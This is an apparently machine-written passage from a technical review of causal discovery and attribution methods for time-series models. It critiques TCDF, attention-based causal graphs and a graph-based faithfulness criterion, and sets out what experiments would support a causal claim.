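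The test does not help when the common cause is missing from the data. In the pool example, suppose the loss starts at 500 and training reduces it to 180. A candidate passes if permuting it raises the loss to at least 244. Permuting the visitors raises it to 820, so TCDF would accept them as a cause of demand, with a delay of two hours. Nauta and colleagues predict this error when a hidden cause affects two series after different delays. They hid the common cause in six such cases, and TCDF reported a false link in two of them.

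When the delays were equal, TCDF correctly detected the hidden cause in all three cases. Each of the two series then appears to cause the other instantly. Nauta and colleagues consider this impossible, so they take it as a sign of a hidden common cause. PCMCI, which tests for conditional independence, reported no false links in any of the nine cases but could not detect the hidden causes. Nauta and colleagues call the permutation an intervention, but it changes only the model's input. They advise treating the resulting graph as hypothetical until experts or experiments confirm it.

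Later results for TCDF are weaker. *VCDF* (2026) reports F1 scores between 0.35 and 0.45 for TCDF on four kinds of synthetic data with 15 variables. VAR-LiNGAM, a statistical method without attention, reached up to 0.69 on the linear data. Newer attention methods also add steps instead of reading causes directly from the weights. *CausalFormer* (2024) traces the model's output back through its layers to find causal links. Using the attention and convolution weights as causal scores instead reduced performance more than any other change tested. *Causal Discovery with Inverted Self-attention for Multivariate Time Series* (2026) combines sparse attention between variables with a separate module that verifies the causal links.

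### Deriving a causal graph from self-attention

Rohekar, Gurwicz and Nisimov (2023), in *Causal Interpretation of Self-Attention in Pre-Trained Transformers*, make the strongest theoretical case for finding causes through attention. They use the whole attention matrix of a transformer's last layer to estimate which items are independent given the others, and then determine which causal graphs fit those independencies, rather than treating a large weight as a cause.

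Their starting point is a linear causal model in which each variable is a weighted sum of its direct causes plus its own noise:

$$X = GX + \Lambda U \quad\Rightarrow\quad X = (I-G)^{-1}\Lambda\,U = MU$$

The matrix $G$ holds the direct effects, $\Lambda$ scales the noise $U$, and $M$ adds up the effects along all paths. If the noise terms are independent with variance 1, the covariance of the variables is $MM^{\top}$. An attention layer computes $Z = AV$, which has the same form as $MU$. If the value vectors at different positions are uncorrelated and have the same variance, the covariance of the outputs is $AA^{\top}$, so $A$ can take the place of $M$.

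Rohekar and colleagues turn $AA^{\top}$ into correlations, calculate partial correlations from them, and give these to a standard causal discovery algorithm. The algorithm returns a set of graphs that are equally consistent with the data and may include hidden common causes. The advantages over plotting the weights are that each input gets its own graph and that two items need not be linked if a third explains their association.

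They prove that the set contains the true graph under these assumptions:

- A causal model generated every training sequence, and each output vector in the last layer uniquely identifies its input item.
- Given its direct causes, a variable is independent of everything except its effects (the causal Markov condition).
- Every independence in the data follows from the graph. Causal researchers call this condition "faithfulness", but it has nothing to do with the faithfulness of an explanation.

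The proof also needs $AA^{\top}$ to be the correct covariance, which is its weakest assumption. Rohekar and colleagues assume the value vectors are uncorrelated, citing the independent columns of the value matrix and the central limit theorem. But that theorem concerns the shape of a distribution and does not make two positions uncorrelated. If two hours have similar hidden states, their value vectors will also be similar. Even with a random value matrix, the value vectors would be uncorrelated only if the hidden states were perpendicular, which is unlikely for neighbouring hours or for states that many layers have mixed. The derivation also leaves out the residual connection around the attention layer.

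The softmax causes another problem. Its weights are all positive, so every correlation calculated from $AA^{\top}$ is positive too. Suppose one item has attention weights of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 and another has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7. Each attends mainly to a different item, but the correlation is still

$$\frac{0.07 + 0.04 + 0.07}{0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01} = 0.33$$

Two independent causes should have a correlation of zero, which this calculation can approach only if their attention weights hardly overlap.

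In their main experiments, Rohekar and colleagues used the graphs to find small sets of words that change BERT's classification of a film review when masked. For reviews of 60 tokens, the sets had 3.5 words on average, compared with 13.1 when they searched by raw attention weight and 6.4 with an improved version of that search. This is good evidence that the method identifies words that influence the model, but it doesn't test whether the method finds causes in the world, because these experiments don't compare the graphs with known causes. A better test would apply the method to simulated time series with a known causal graph.

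### The graph-based criterion of July 2026

*The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* proposes another use of graphs, which is to describe the dependencies a model has learned rather than causes in the world. The paper argues that "flat" scores, which are calculated without accounting for other inputs that may carry an input's effect, cannot describe these dependencies faithfully. It does not object to giving each input a single number.

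The proposed graph has an arrow from a past reading to a forecast if the forecast still depends on the reading once all the other inputs and forecasts are known. An explanation is "DAG-faithful" if its graph implies the same independences. (A DAG is a directed acyclic graph, one whose arrows never form a loop.)

The main argument compares two models on data in which the second reading partly depends on the first, $x_2 = \delta x_1 + \varepsilon$:

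$$f_1 = \beta x_2, \qquad f_2 = \beta x_2 + \gamma x_1$$

Only $f_2$ uses $x_1$ directly. A score could measure how far the expected forecast moves when only $x_1$ is known. This score is proportional to $|\beta\delta|$ for the first model and $|\beta\delta + \gamma|$ for the second. With $\beta = 1$, $\delta = 0.5$ and $\gamma = -1$, both expressions equal 0.5, so the score cannot distinguish a direct effect from one that passes through $x_2$.

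This is correct for that kind of score, but the paper extends the conclusion too far by claiming that SHAP would also give $x_1$ some credit in the first model, whichever way SHAP handles absent inputs. In the paper's own experiment, KernelSHAP, TimeSHAP and all four gradient methods correctly gave $x_1$ a score of 0.00 for $f_1$ and a positive score for $f_2$. They failed only on a third model, which contained an extra term that is always zero on real data. The earlier example of two models that differ only when a sensor breaks has the same difficulty.

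The third model also shows a problem with the criterion. In that example, $x_2$ always equals $\delta x_1$, so once one reading is known, the other adds no information. Under the paper's definition, neither reading then has an arrow to the forecast, even for the model $f_1 = \beta x_2$. A graph with no arrows describes that model poorly. This problem matters in practice because many real series contain near-duplicates.

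The paper does not test attention and dismisses it in one clause because the weights have no formal connection to conditional independence. Raw weights fail the criterion for better reasons. The criterion requires a score of zero wherever an arrow is missing, but softmax weights are never exactly zero. It also requires equal scores for models that give the same forecasts on all real data, but Wiegreffe and Pinter showed, by training adversaries, that models with nearly the same predictions can have very different attention weights.

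The general claim that no flat score can work is therefore not proved, although the warning about indirect effects is sound. The paper recommends a table with an entry for each combination of source variable, target variable and lag, but does not specify how to calculate the entries. FIT and WinIT, two existing methods that replace missing readings with plausible generated values, correctly gave $x_1$ no credit in the first and third models, but they also gave it 0.00 in $f_2$, which does use it.

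Even a perfect solution would not show what causes what in the world. In the pool example, the correct graph of the model has an arrow from visitors to the forecast.

### What would support a causal claim

An experiment gives the most direct evidence. The city could close the pool on 50 randomly chosen days, keep it open on 50 others, and compare demand at the same hour. Random selection makes the two groups of days about equally hot on average. With the example's variance of 500, the standard error of the difference would be about 4.5 megawatts. If closing the pool kept 200 visitors away, demand would fall by 32 megawatts under a causal reading of the model. The experiment would easily detect a drop that large, but in this example it would find a difference close to zero.

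Experiments are often too expensive or unethical, especially in medicine. A natural experiment can take their place if something changes the supposed cause for reasons unrelated to the outcome. If a pump failure closes the pool, one can compare demand that day with demand on similar days when the pool was open. The comparison would be misleading if pumps failed mostly in hot weather, because the weather would then be a confounder that affects both closures and demand.

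Without either kind of experiment, estimating a causal effect requires a design with stated assumptions. The analyst specifies the cause, the outcome and the time between them, lists the factors that might affect both cause and outcome, and adjusts for them. In the pool example, adjusting for temperature reduces the estimated effect of 100 visitors from 16 megawatts to zero. In the drug example, comparing patients of equal severity shows that treatment lowers the death rate from 50 to 40% in more severe cases and from 10 to 5% in less severe ones. This conclusion assumes that severity is the only common cause of treatment and death, so the analysis should also estimate how strong an unrecorded common cause would have to be to reverse it.

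Attention weights can help decide which candidate causes to investigate first. Nauta and colleagues also see causal discovery as a way to form hypotheses and prioritise experiments. Experts should suggest candidates too, because a real cause can have a low weight when its effect passes through another recorded variable, as in one of the artificial systems in *FADO*.
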